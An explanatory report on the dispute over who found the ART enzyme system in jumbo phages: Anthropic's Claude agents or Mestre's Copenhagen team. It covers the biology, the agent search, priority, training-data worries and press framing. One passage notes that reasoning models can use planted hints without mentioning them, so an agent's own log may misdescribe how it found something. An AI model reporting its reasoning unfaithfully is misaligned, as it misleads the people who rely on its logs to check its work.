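# Scientific credit for AI discoveries after the Mestre–Anthropic dispute over the ART enzyme system

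## The announcement, the objection and the biology behind them

The dispute over scientific credit for the ART enzyme system began in September 2026. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic reported in a post, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its AI model, Claude, had found an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) noted in a round-up of press reports that the team had published nothing on them. But the team had shared unpublished information with Claude during its work, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained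 later models on it, which Anthropic denied. The central claims of the two accounts can both be true, since Claude may have found ART by reading raw DNA sequences, with no help from Copenhagen, even if Mestre's team found it earlier.

One sentence of the announcement conflicts with Mestre's account. Anthropic wrote that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the features that define the system. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) reprinted the passage. If a group in Copenhagen noticed those features a year earlier, the sentence is wrong, even if Anthropic had no way of knowing. In a later statement to The New York Times, the company said more narrowly that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Mestre's claim does not contradict that statement, because it concerns unpublished work.

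The dispute raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is who saw the system first. This is a matter of priority, the recognised claim to have found something first, and it depends on prior work, meaning earlier findings on the same subject, published or not. The second is whether anything passed from Mestre's team to Anthropic or its model. If nothing did, this is a case of independent discovery, in which two parties make the same finding and neither draws on the other. Mestre's worry is that information passed through user transcripts, the stored record of what people write to an AI model and what it answers. The third is how much of the find was Claude's own. Anthropic set about 950 agents to work on the search. An agent is a copy of an AI model that receives a task and some tools and works through the task by itself. People wrote the opening prompt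 and did the laboratory work.

### Phages and reverse transcriptases

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It attaches to a cell, injects its genetic material and uses the cell's machinery to make more phages. In many species, the cell then bursts. Most phages carry little DNA. Lambda, a standard laboratory phage, has about 48,500 letters. Jumbo phages, the kind in which ART occurs, have unusually large genomes, and virologists usually set the threshold at 200,000 letters. Much of the extra length consists of genes whose function is unknown, so these viruses are a reasonable place to look for unfamiliar molecular machinery. Endpoints News' *A Jennifer Doudna-led team finds a new CRISPR enzyme* reports that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, found a relative of the CRISPR gene-editing enzymes in such phages.

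Cells store their instructions in DNA and copy the ones they need into RNA, a closely related molecule, in a step called transcription. Some of the RNA then serves as a recipe for a protein. RNA that does other work is called non-coding, as is the DNA it is copied from. A reverse transcriptase copies in the opposite direction, making DNA from an RNA template. HIV depends on one to get its genes into human chromosomes. Laboratories routinely use others to make DNA copies of RNA and, more recently, to edit genomes.

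Bacteria have many reverse transcriptases, and biologists are still working out what they do. Mestre has worked on this problem for years. *UG/Abi*, by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, described a highly diverse family of these enzymes with links to bacterial defence. The field is small. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR, co-authored that paper, and Anthropic printed his favourable comment on ART in its announcement.

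The defensive reverse transcriptases make very different products. Some write an entirely new gene when a phage attacks. Others make a chain of a single repeated DNA letter or many copies of a short sequence in a row. Each product protects the cell differently, so a biologist who finds a reverse transcriptase in a new genome can guess its chemistry but little about its purpose. ART is more puzzling still because its enzyme belongs to the phage, not to the bacterium under attack.

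### How CRISPR uses its repeats

CRISPR is a defence system that bacteria and some other single-celled organisms use against phages. The name stands for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats" and describes a stretch of DNA in which one short sequence, roughly 30 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) long, recurs at even intervals. A run of similar DNA units like this is called a repeat array. The gaps between the repeats in a CRISPR array hold spacers, snippets of DNA that the cell or its ancestors took from phages during earlier infections. The array therefore serves as a record of past infections.

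To use the array, the cell first transcribes it into one long RNA. Enzymes cut this into short guide RNAs, each containing one spacer, and each guide joins a Cas protein. If a phage then injects genetic material that matches the spacer, the guide pairs with it letter by letter. This activates the Cas protein, which often cuts up the phage's genetic material. Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* describes the six known types of CRISPR as variations on this scheme. In one variant, a protein instead uses up a substance the cell needs to function, which stalls the virus.

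CRISPR became so useful to biotechnology because separate parts of the system find the target and cut it. To cut somewhere else in a genome, a researcher can keep the same Cas protein and change only the guide, which has about twenty letters that match the target. Redesigning a protein to recognise a new stretch of DNA is far harder. People who search genomes for new tools therefore pay attention when they find a repeat array beside an enzyme that works on DNA or RNA. The array might store guides that direct the enzyme to its targets.

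This hope has since come true at least once more. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes TIGR-Tas, which Zhang's team found by starting from a structural feature of the CRISPR protein Cas9. It too has a repeat array that encodes RNA guides and occurs mostly in phages.

On its own, though, an array of repeats is weak evidence. Repetitive DNA is common, and most of it doesn't guide anything. The human genome, for example, contains many tandem repeats, which forensic laboratories use to tell people apart but which have no CRISPR-like role. So the layout is a good reason to run experiments, but not enough to predict their results.

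### What ART consists of

ART has three parts, close together in the phage's DNA. The first is the gene for the reverse transcriptase, and the second is a partner gene beside it, which encodes a protein of unknown function. The third is the repeat array, a long run of non-coding DNA in evenly spaced units of about 200 nucleotides. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and the company claims novelty for what lies around the enzyme's gene.

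Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the technical report behind the announcement, that bacterial reverse transcriptases often come with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs from the same spot in the genome. ART looks unusual because of its long array. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a handful of other systems combine such features, and that all of them are programmable and carry out operations like cutting, copying and pasting DNA.

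That argument rests on a resemblance to CRISPR that is loose in places. A CRISPR repeat and its spacer total about 60 nucleotides, roughly a third of one ART unit. CRISPR also keeps its variable information in spacers between near-identical repeats. If ART's array holds guides, their instructions presumably lie in the differences between units, but this is conjecture until someone finds what the resulting RNAs attach to.

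In laboratory experiments, Anthropic's scientists found that the array yields a great deal of RNA while a *Staphylococcus* phage infects its host, and that this RNA appears as separate short molecules instead of one long strand. Yoon and colleagues take this to suggest that a repertoire of distinct RNAs directs the reverse transcriptase. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) concludes more modestly that the repeats do something, though nobody can tell what. Even this may slightly overstate the evidence, because infected cells transcribe plenty of DNA, and the separate molecules hint at a function more than they demonstrate one.

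The experiment also did not test the enzyme itself. Making RNA from the array is ordinary transcription, which needs no reverse transcriptase. The enzyme's own step would be to turn some RNA back into DNA, and nobody has observed this. Yoon and colleagues state that they "have not shown that the RT is active", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. For now, the enzyme is called a reverse transcriptase because its gene resembles those of reverse transcriptases that other laboratories have tested. Such a resemblance is usually a good guide, but it is not proof, since an enzyme can lose its activity during evolution and still look much like its relatives.

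What ART does for the phage is also unknown. It might help the virus get past its host's defences or fight off rival phages, or it might do something with no precedent. No experiment has shown ART editing a gene. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, wrote that, according to Anthropic, researchers must find the targets of the short RNAs, the role of the partner protein and how the whole system is regulated before anyone can discuss using ART as a tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear.

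Anthropic and Mestre are disputing credit for noticing that this enzyme occurs alongside a partner gene and a striking array of repeats. Neither can claim to have found the enzyme first, since it was already in the literature, and neither has publicly shown how ART works.

### The course of events

Mestre says he first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. Anthropic formed its biology research group in the spring of 2026 and had its laboratory running at about the same time, without telling the public. The open dispute lasted a few weeks that autumn.

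- 18 September: TechCrunch reported that Anthropic runs a wet laboratory, one for physical experiments as opposed to computing, in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company confirmed that the laboratory existed and declined to say what it worked on.
- 23 September: Anthropic announced ART and introduced the research group. With the announcement it released the technical report, whose six authors all gave Anthropic as their affiliation. The company called the report a preprint, that is, a paper its authors make public before peer review. Amodei wrote on X of a "Claude-led discovery".
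- 27 September: The New York Times published a story by Carl Zimmer with Mestre's objection and Anthropic's reply. A reprint followed the next day, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).
- 28 September: MIT Technology Review took up the wider question of when an AI can count as a discoverer. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the article, it also reported that Mestre would stop using Claude in spite of Anthropic's denial.
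- 8 October: CNN carried a longer report, Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy. Here’s why*. Mestre told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said that he could not demonstrate it. Anthropic did not answer CNN's emailed request for comment.
- 11 October: Anthropic's preprint appeared on bioRxiv, the server where biologists commonly post papers ahead of review. The date comes from Recul.

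The bioRxiv posting moved the paper from a company website to a public archive that other biologists routinely read and cite. bioRxiv screens submissions but does not peer-review them or judge whether their conclusions hold. Anyone could now examine Anthropic's account of ART, but Mestre's evidence was unpublished doctoral work, and Recul observed on 16 October that outsiders could not yet compare the two.

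## Anthropic's case that Claude found something new

In its announcement, Anthropic starts its case with several tools that began when a scientist noticed something odd. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, were found in bacterial immune systems and later launched the biotechnology industry. Taq polymerase came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring and became the basis of PCR, the standard way of copying DNA in a test tube. CRISPR first drew attention as a strange repeat in bacterial DNA. The company says it formed its research group to see whether general AI models could make such discoveries faster and more systematic. On this view, ART counts as a success even though its function is unknown, because the biologists who first described CRISPR repeats in 1987 didn't know what those did either.

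The examples are all successes, though. Biologists have found many odd repeats since 1987, and most never became tools, so the history shows that ART might matter but not how likely that is.

Yoon and colleagues make a related argument about scale. Sequence databases hold billions of proteins and double in size every four years. Much of the growth comes from metagenomics, the sequencing of all the DNA in a sample of soil, water or gut contents without growing the organisms first. Nobody can read that much, so biologists rely on pipelines, chains of programs that search for relatives of a known system and sort the hits by features chosen in advance. Pipelines miss oddities that those features don't capture, so an expert still has to look over the results of large surveys, and the number of experts is growing more slowly than the databases. Yoon and colleagues wanted to know whether a language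 model could do part of the expert's job.

The usual programs for finding CRISPR arrays look for repeats of a few dozen letters with gaps of similar length, and ART's units of about 200 letters fall outside their normal settings. But general software for finding tandem repeats has existed since the 1990s and can handle units of that size. A biologist who had thought to run it on the DNA beside these genes would probably have found the array. Anthropic claims that Claude looked for repeats without anyone suggesting it.

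### The search

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search began with a single written brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. A cluster is a group of proteins with similar sequences, so a search can examine one representative instead of every member. The agents were copies of Claude Mythos 5 working through Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets the model write and run programs. For each task, one agent planned and carried out the work, and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks themselves when something seemed worth following up.

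The agents first pulled the reverse transcriptases out of the database, which gave about 200,000 clusters, or roughly one in 9,500. They then looked at which other genes sit near the genes for these enzymes. Bacteria and phages often keep genes that work together side by side, so if genes for one protein family repeatedly appear next to those for reverse transcriptases in unrelated genomes, the two probably share a function. The agents scored 3,564 candidate partner families and filed 19 reports for people to read.

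Anthropic used rounder numbers in its announcement than Yoon and colleagues did, and newspapers repeated them. For instance, the Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports 3,500 candidates and 20 finalists.

| | Technical report | Announcement and press reports based on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 949 sessions | about 950 agents |
| Text processed | 215.6 million tokens | about 210 million tokens |
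| Elapsed time | 21.5 hours | 21 hours |
| Candidates | 3,564 partner families | about 3,500 systems |
| Passed on for closer study | 19 reports | 20 candidates |

None of these gaps affects the argument. The wording in the fourth row matters a little more. A partner family is only a group of similar proteins found near the enzymes, and most of the 3,564 were leads, so calling them all "systems" overstates the discovery.

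A token is a fragment of text, often a few letters long, and the average session used about 227,000 of them. The 21.5 hours are elapsed time, with many sessions running side by side. According to 张, Anthropic expects that genome mining of this kind, if it scales, could compress weeks or months of expert analysis into hours. That seems plausible for the computer work, but the comparison leaves out the time people spent afterwards on the reports and in the laboratory. The time saved also depends on how many of the 19 reports were useful. Anthropic built its announcement on one of them, and if the other 18 were poor leads, the method would save an expert less time than the speed of the search suggests.

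The claim of autonomy covers only part of the work. According to the technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, the search ran "without human intervention" until the agents delivered their written reports. In a second phase, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's case is therefore strongest for the claim that Claude picked ART out of the database, and weaker if "discovered" covers everything the paper reports about the system. Amodei allowed for this when he wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Reuters was more cautious from the start. Its story, which ran as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), described Claude as helping to discover the system, while Anthropic had written "autonomously discovered".

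### How one agent noticed the repeats

The search was built around proteins, but ART's array is non-coding DNA, so it has no entry in a protein database. To see the array, an agent had to fetch the DNA around one of the enzymes and examine the sequence.

One agent did this on what Constantin calls a side path. It was examining an unusual reverse transcriptase from a phage and could see the raw sequence beside the gene. It wrote in its working notes that a repeat was visible "by eye." It then counted the units, compared the arrangement with systems already described, and looked for earlier papers on it. It filed ART as a candidate new system for people to review only after these checks.

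"By eye" is a figure of speech, since the model receives DNA as text. A person would struggle to spot the repeats in that text, because a unit of 200 letters fills several lines on a screen and its next copy may differ in places. Biologists normally find such repeats with software or with a dot plot, a graph that compares a sequence with itself and shows repeats as parallel diagonal lines. A language model routinely compares each stretch of text with what came before, so this may be one of the tasks on which it has a real advantage over a human expert.

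The agent's sequence of steps also counts in Anthropic's favour, and is much the same as a careful graduate student would have followed. It is easy to see false patterns in long runs of letters, and the agent's count was a first check against that. Comparing the array with known families guarded against announcing a familiar system as a new one.

The literature search could find a published description of ART only if the description used words the agent thought to search for. This is a serious limit for a system nobody has named, because an earlier paper might mention the repeats in a supplementary table or show them in a figure without comment. The search also could not find unpublished work. It therefore supports Anthropic's later statement that it knew of no published description of ART, but it cannot show that nobody had seen ART before. A human reviewer who repeated the same search could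 not have shown that either.

### The evidence from inside the model

As part of the evidence that the agent found the repeats by reading the DNA, Yoon and colleagues cite session transcripts, which record what the agents read, wrote and ran during the search. These are separate from the user transcripts, on which Anthropic says it did not train Claude. The session transcripts date from before anyone disputed the finding, so they are better evidence than a later reconstruction would be.

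A log of this kind can still be inaccurate, because language models do not always describe faithfully how they reach an answer. In 2025 Anthropic's own researchers reported that reasoning models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An agent could therefore write that it saw a pattern by eye when something else had prompted the idea.

Each token a language model reads produces a pattern of numerical activity in its network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, try to isolate the parts of this activity that respond to one kind of input and then test whether the model's behaviour depends on them. Yoon and colleagues report that Mythos 5 has internal signals that respond to repeated DNA, and they attribute the agent's recognition of the array to these signals.

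The finding fits what researchers already knew about language models. In 2022 a team at Anthropic described induction heads, small components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Models learn this early in training because ordinary text is full of repetition. It would not be very surprising if a large model also trained on a lot of DNA had a similar mechanism for repeated sequences.

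The strength of the attribution depends on how it was tested. If the agent stops noticing repeats when researchers suppress the signals, it relies on those signals to notice them. Finding that the signals are active when the agent comments on the repeats is weaker evidence, because many other things in the network are active then too.

If the causal claim holds in full, the agent's recognition of the array depended on the DNA it was reading, which is evidence against the agent only reciting a memorised description. The claim does not explain why the agent was examining that stretch of DNA. A model that had picked up some hint about these enzymes during training might have been more likely to inspect the DNA around their genes, and it would then have recognised the repeats through the same signals. One could test for memory by giving the model only the enzyme's protein sequence and asking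 what lies beside its gene. The protein sequence does not reveal the array, so a correct answer would suggest that the model had encountered the system before.

The signals also cannot explain why the agent thought the repeats were important. They respond to repeated DNA in general, and the agents must have come across a lot of it in 21 hours. The agent needed some knowledge of biology to pick out this array, namely that a long array next to a reverse transcriptase is unusual and that repeats of this kind turned out to matter in CRISPR. "Recognising repeats" therefore describes only part of what the agent did. Claude presumably learned the biology from published papers, as a student would, and people don't usually deny students credit for using such background knowledge.

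### What the laboratory work added

The short RNAs that Anthropic's scientists detected are an important part of the company's case, because an array that looks interesting on a screen might do nothing in a cell. Constantin reports that in previously published data on a *Staphylococcus* phage, the array's RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

That is a lot for a small piece of non-coding DNA. ART arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of the repeat. If each copy marks one unit of about 200 letters, the longest arrays have about 4,200 letters, which is about 2% of the smallest genome that qualifies as jumbo. At its peak, then, the array would supply at least four times as much RNA as its length alone would predict. That makes stray transcription a less convincing explanation, but the RNA could still be abundant without being useful, because cells can be slow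 to break down short, tightly folded RNAs. The 8% is also a maximum, from one phage at one time point.

The separate RNAs are the more suggestive part of the result, because a single long RNA would have been hard to tell apart from ordinary read-through, where the cell's machinery starts transcribing at a neighbouring gene and continues into the array. Distinct short pieces mean either that each unit has its own start signal or that something cuts a long RNA at regular places, as happens in CRISPR. ART arrays have no cas genes nearby, so if ART does cut its RNA, the partner protein, the reverse transcriptase or an enzyme of the host cell must do the cutting. The experiments so far have not shown which.

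The *Staphylococcus* data were public before Claude looked at them, so anyone who thought to check that part of the genome could have found the RNAs. If no one had described them in print, that also helps Anthropic's case, because it supports Yoon and colleagues' view that the bottleneck was finding someone with the time and curiosity to examine existing measurements.

### What the company claimed as new and what it conceded

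Anthropic claims that the combination of enzyme, array and partner gene is new, and Yoon and colleagues present it as a new family. Each part has precedents, and the company conceded that the enzyme was already known.

The partner gene is new in that nobody had described it as part of such a system. The combination of enzyme, partner and non-coding RNA is common in bacteria. The best-known example is the retron, a defence system in which a reverse transcriptase turns part of a neighbouring RNA into DNA. Without its array, ART would look unfamiliar but fairly typical to a biologist.

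Repeat arrays have also been found beside reverse transcriptases before, which complicates the claim of novelty. Some CRISPR systems include a reverse transcriptase, which lets them store snippets copied from RNA as well as from DNA. Anyone who finds an array next to such an enzyme has to rule out an odd variant of these systems, which biologists have known about for years. The main evidence that ART is not one is its lack of cas genes, and its long units are further evidence.

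Amodei also acknowledged that a team at Stanford had earlier found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found", according to Bot Mutiny, which cites a TechCrunch story. Bot Mutiny names neither the Stanford system nor a paper on it, so it is hard to judge how much this concession matters. If the two systems share only a general layout, it does little to weaken Anthropic's case, since Anthropic itself wrote that a handful of known systems have similar features. But if the Stanford system also has a reverse transcriptase with a repeat array and a partner gene, much less of ART is new than the announcement suggests, regardless of what happened in Copenhagen.

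Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in both biology and AI. The biological work includes searches of sequence databases that produced industrial enzymes, antibiotics and genome-engineering tools, discoveries that began with a researcher inspecting sequences, and studies of reverse transcriptases that work with partner proteins and non-coding RNAs. The AI work includes multi-agent systems that produced drug candidates, protein designs and hypotheses later confirmed in the laboratory, and agents that carried out chemical syntheses or data analyses from start to finish. Yoon and colleagues therefore claim only that a model can notice an anomaly nobody told it to look for and follow it up without help, not that ART is the first biological finding from an AI system.

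Mestre's papers on bacterial reverse transcriptases are part of the same biological literature, but whether they were cited would do little to settle the dispute. None of them included what he says his team knew about the repeats, so Yoon and colleagues could have credited that knowledge only if someone had told them about it.

Feng Zhang read the preprint and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", adding that it "merits further investigation". He also reportedly described the work as an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. Zhang has worked on reverse transcriptases with Mestre and has found a repeat-based system in phages himself, so he was well placed to recognise ART if it had already appeared in a prominent paper. But Anthropic chose this comment for its own announcement, and "contributing to" a discovery is a weaker phrase than the one in its headline.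 Calling the finding intriguing also doesn't establish who saw it first.

Other researchers have begun to cite the preprint. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), a paper from Google, cites it alongside Google's Co-Scientist and the Virtual Lab, a group of AI agents that designed antibody fragments against the COVID-19 virus. This shows that people who build such systems see the ART search as part of their field. The citation does not independently confirm the biology, and the paper is about a different kind of molecule.

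If specialists in Copenhagen saw the system first, that would damage Anthropic's claim to be first. But it would also be reasonably good evidence that the agent can tell an interesting anomaly from a dull one, provided that no information had passed from the specialists to the model beforehand. With one general instruction, the agent would have picked out, from about 200,000 enzyme clusters, something that the specialists had independently judged worth years of work.

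Anthropic last modified its online announcement on 28 October, a month after Mestre's objection became public. In the introduction, the company still writes that Claude "discovered a novel enzyme system" with only high-level direction from its scientists.

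## Mestre's claim and the reports of a stolen discovery

Mario Rodríguez Mestre was publishing on bacterial reverse transcriptases years before Anthropic had a biology group. In 2020 he and his colleagues surveyed retrons, bacterial defence systems that include a reverse transcriptase and its RNA. They found that retrons generally also have a third part, either a separate protein or an extra domain fused to the enzyme, and sorted them into 13 types by that part.

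The UG/Abi paper came out in 2022, the year Mestre says he first saw the ART enzymes. "UG" stands for unknown groups, which are reverse transcriptases that had no known function. "Abi" stands for abortive infection, a defence in which an infected cell shuts down or dies before the phage inside it can multiply. Mestre, Gao and colleagues, including Feng Zhang, expanded the family to 42 groups and found that most of the enzymes probably work with proteins from neighbouring genes. They showed in the laboratory that four of the new groups protect bacteria against phages. They also found one of the systems in phages that infect gut bacteria, so Mestre had already come across phage reverse transcriptases.

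In both studies, Mestre started from the enzyme and looked at the genes around it, as Claude's agents later did. A specialist who works this way could easily have found ART, so his claim is credible. The papers don't prove it, though, because neither describes ART's repeat array.

### What Mestre says his team knew

Mestre made his case in interviews, first with The New York Times. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, he came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He was less exact about when the team knew of the repeats, saying "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago."

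Anthropic concedes that the enzyme was already known and claims only the array of repeats and the partner gene as new. Mestre has said only that his team has known about the array for more than one year, although some newspapers gave the date as 2022. He spoke in late September 2026, so his team would have known about it by September 2025, roughly half a year before Anthropic formed its research group.

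He has said less in public about the partner gene. In an interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, published in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said the overlap goes beyond similar protein families to the same genes in the same viruses. The plural "genes" could refer to the enzyme and its partner, but the interview is translated, so the wording is weak evidence.

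This is a much stronger claim than saying the two groups shared an interest, because protein families are broad and two laboratories can work on the same family for years without studying the same system. It is also easy to check, because public databases give every sequence an identifier. If the Copenhagen team's list of jumbotrons and Anthropic's list of ARTs have the same entries, both groups were studying the same system.

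During this time the team was also using Claude. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, the agency's earlier summary of the Times story, reports three years of regular use. According to Bot Mutiny, the team wrote code and drafted manuscripts with Anthropic's models. Recul, drawing on CNN's report, says Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. In the interview Sabah printed, he said extensions also gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack, a workplace chat program.

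Of this material, a model could have learned the most about the repeats from Mestre's draft chapters, because they explain the finding and why it matters. A script that sorts genomes may give little hint of why someone wants them sorted. Whether anything from his account could have been used to train a model depends on how Anthropic handles user data, which Mestre cannot see.

### What he suspects and what he cannot show

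Mestre asserts that his team made the same finding first, but he only suspects that its work helped Claude. He told Anadolu Ajansı that he could not say for certain whether Claude had drawn on his unpublished work. He said he worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", and he told the Times that he thought it important to raise the possibility. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking anything.

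Mestre's suspicion could be right even if nobody stole anything. Companies assemble training data largely by automated means, so a conversation could in principle enter a dataset without any employee reading it. A model might then have learned something from his drafts even if nobody at Anthropic had ever heard of jumbotrons. In that case, ART would not be an independent discovery, but most people would hesitate to call it theft, since theft normally requires intent. This is close to what Mestre described, but most headlines did not allow for the possibility.

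The *Media Monitor* digest of MIT Technology Review's article, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), gives a different version of the suspicion, in which Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Taken literally, this would mean that employees had read a customer's chats, a more serious charge than careless training, but the wording may be a loose paraphrase. Anthropic addressed both versions in its statement to the Times, saying that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to them.

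Mestre also objects to calling the discovery autonomous, whether or not there was a leak. He told Anadolu Ajansı that the agents had received a narrow biological problem, reverse transcriptases, and a dataset that experts had computed in advance. He would call the result AI-assisted science even if Claude reached it entirely independently of his work. Recul reports that he made a similar point to CNN, saying that the search probably relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous" implies.

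The stronger part of this objection is that the problem was narrow. Somebody at Anthropic chose a family of enzymes that specialists already considered rewarding to study, which removed most of the database from the search. The point about prepared data seems weaker, because nearly all computational biologists work on data that others have collected and organised. Mestre's own survey of retrons started from an existing collection of reverse transcriptases, and few would say that this made the survey any less his.

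Mestre's demands are mostly about control over data. He wants AI companies to publish clear retention policies, ask for explicit consent instead of relying on vague defaults, and keep the material a model handles while answering separate from its training data. He also wants researchers to be able to audit which connected services an agent can reach. With such records, he could have checked much of his suspicion himself.

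### Shipman's remark

Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, gave Mestre's account some outside support. He told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Shipman's laboratory turns retrons into tools for editing genomes, so he is in a good position to know what people in the field discuss.

But it isn't clear what he meant by "these systems". If he meant the reverse transcriptases, he was repeating something Anthropic had already conceded. If he meant the enzymes together with their arrays, then Anthropic's statement that Claude noticed them first is wrong, regardless of what happened in Copenhagen. The context suggests the second reading, since the remark would hardly be a criticism otherwise. Still, it is a single sentence in a newspaper, and no paper or dataset supports it.

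On the second reading, the remark also weakens Mestre's position. If many people knew about the arrays, his team may not have been first either. There would also be less reason to suspect that his chats were the source. Traces of what many specialists know tend to appear in conference abstracts, posters, code repositories and supplementary files, and a model could have picked up a hint from any of these. Anthropic's biologists could also have heard about the arrays from colleagues.

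### What outsiders can inspect

Mestre's papers, which anyone can read, show that he knows these enzymes well and was interested in them before the dispute. A copy of his profile on the social network Bluesky identifies him as a doctoral student at Copenhagen and lists CRISPR and defence systems among his interests. He had also reposted a thread about antiviral reverse transcriptases and the origin of telomerase, the enzyme that maintains the ends of chromosomes. Neither the papers nor the profile mentions a repeat array in a jumbo phage.

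The documents that could establish this are private. The most useful would be a dated file that lists particular phage genomes and notes the repeats beside the enzyme. A draft that only describes the enzymes as interesting would not be enough, because they were already in the literature. Google Drive keeps earlier versions of documents and Slack messages are dated, so if the team wrote about the repeats in 2025, it should be able to show this easily. An independent biologist could compare the file with Anthropic's preprint and report the result, so the team would not have to publish unfinished work.

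His Claude account, which gave rise to the suspicion, may also hold evidence for his claim to have been first. If he discussed the repeats there, the conversations should have dates, and with his permission Anthropic could confirm when he first described them.

Danish universities hold doctoral defences in public, so other biologists should eventually be able to read what he wrote about these systems in his dissertation. If he completes it after September 2026, he would still need the earlier drafts to establish the dates, because he could have revised the text after reading Anthropic's report.

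Even perfect dated records from Copenhagen would show only that Mestre saw the system first. They would not settle how much credit he should get for unpublished work, or show whether any of it reached Claude.

### From "cast doubt" to "stolen"

The first headlines, including the one on the cautious Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, appeared before anyone had objected. The Times then reported Mestre's claim. Its story ran in The Irish Times with a headline about whether the AI had "really" made a discovery on its own. In the summary line below, a scientist "cast doubt" on the company's claim, and in the photo caption, an expert says that his team had shared its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. None of this goes beyond what Mestre said. But the headline is slightly off target, because it is about how much of the discovery was Claude's, while the news was that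 somebody else might have made it first.

CNN and the American television stations that carried its story were vaguer. The stations ran it as Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The title is accurate, but readers learn almost nothing from it about who disputes what. Recul wrote that Claude "spotted" a pattern that a researcher "says he saw first". This wording is better because it makes the disagreement clear and attributes the claim to him.

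ThePrint, an Indian news site, presented the dispute as a choice between discovery and theft. Bot Mutiny links to its article, whose web address contains the words "did Claude discover a new enzyme or stole a biologist's work". That choice leaves out the accidental training that worried Mestre and the possibility that both groups found ART independently, in which case Claude discovered the system but Mestre saw it first. A reader who accepts the choice will treat any evidence for Mestre's dates as evidence of theft, and Anthropic's denial of theft as a refutation of his dates.

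In Turkey the story changed between September and October. Anadolu Ajansı's headline of 28 September said Mestre suspected that he had trained the AI, which is close to what he said. The article was less precise, reporting that the team had provided important findings "to Anthropic", although the Times had reported that they shared information with Claude. The difference is considerable because a scientist who sends results to a company expects people there to read them, whereas someone who types them into a chatbot may assume that nobody will.

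On 16 October Sabah ran a headline with the phrase "stolen scientific discovery" in quotation marks, alongside the word "claim". Mestre does not use the phrase in the interview below the headline, though the quotation marks suggest that somebody did. In the standfirst, Sabah wrote that the announcement had become a major copyright and ethics crisis and that Mestre had implied Claude copied his research by accessing his unpublished data. In the interview, Mestre declined to say whether Claude had used his work.

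Nothing in the story supports the word "copyright" either. Copyright protects the wording of a dissertation, not the fact that certain viruses carry a certain repeat, and nobody had accused Anthropic of reproducing Mestre's text. "Ethics crisis" is harder to refute because it has no clear meaning, but the evidence for it was one scientist's concern and a company's denial.

Anadolu Ajansı had spoken to Mestre directly rather than relying on other outlets, and the text that Sabah printed includes his caution. But the agency's reporter also raised the question of "theft" in the body of the article, as something the affair brings to mind. The exaggeration therefore came partly from the headline and partly from the report's framing.

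The Spanish news site elDiario.es covered the story as a national one. Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, introduced Mestre as a Spanish biologist who suspects that AI has robbed him of his ideas. "Suspects" is fair, but "robbed" goes further than Mestre's worry about training. The part of the headline that quotes him is about his decision to leave Claude and recommend that others look for alternatives. The word "también" ("also") presents his case as one of several.

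The summary beneath this headline makes a more consequential error, reporting that Mestre maintains he "described" the system in 2022. Biologists usually take describing a system to mean publishing an account of it, and the team had published nothing on this one. The Times dated only his first encounter with the enzymes to 2022, and quoted him as saying "more than one year ago" about the repeats. A Spanish reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had overlooked a four-year-old paper, which would be a much simpler case of failing to credit earlier work. The summary also describes the scientific community as "in shock", whereas the Times had written that "some scientists" doubted the achievement.

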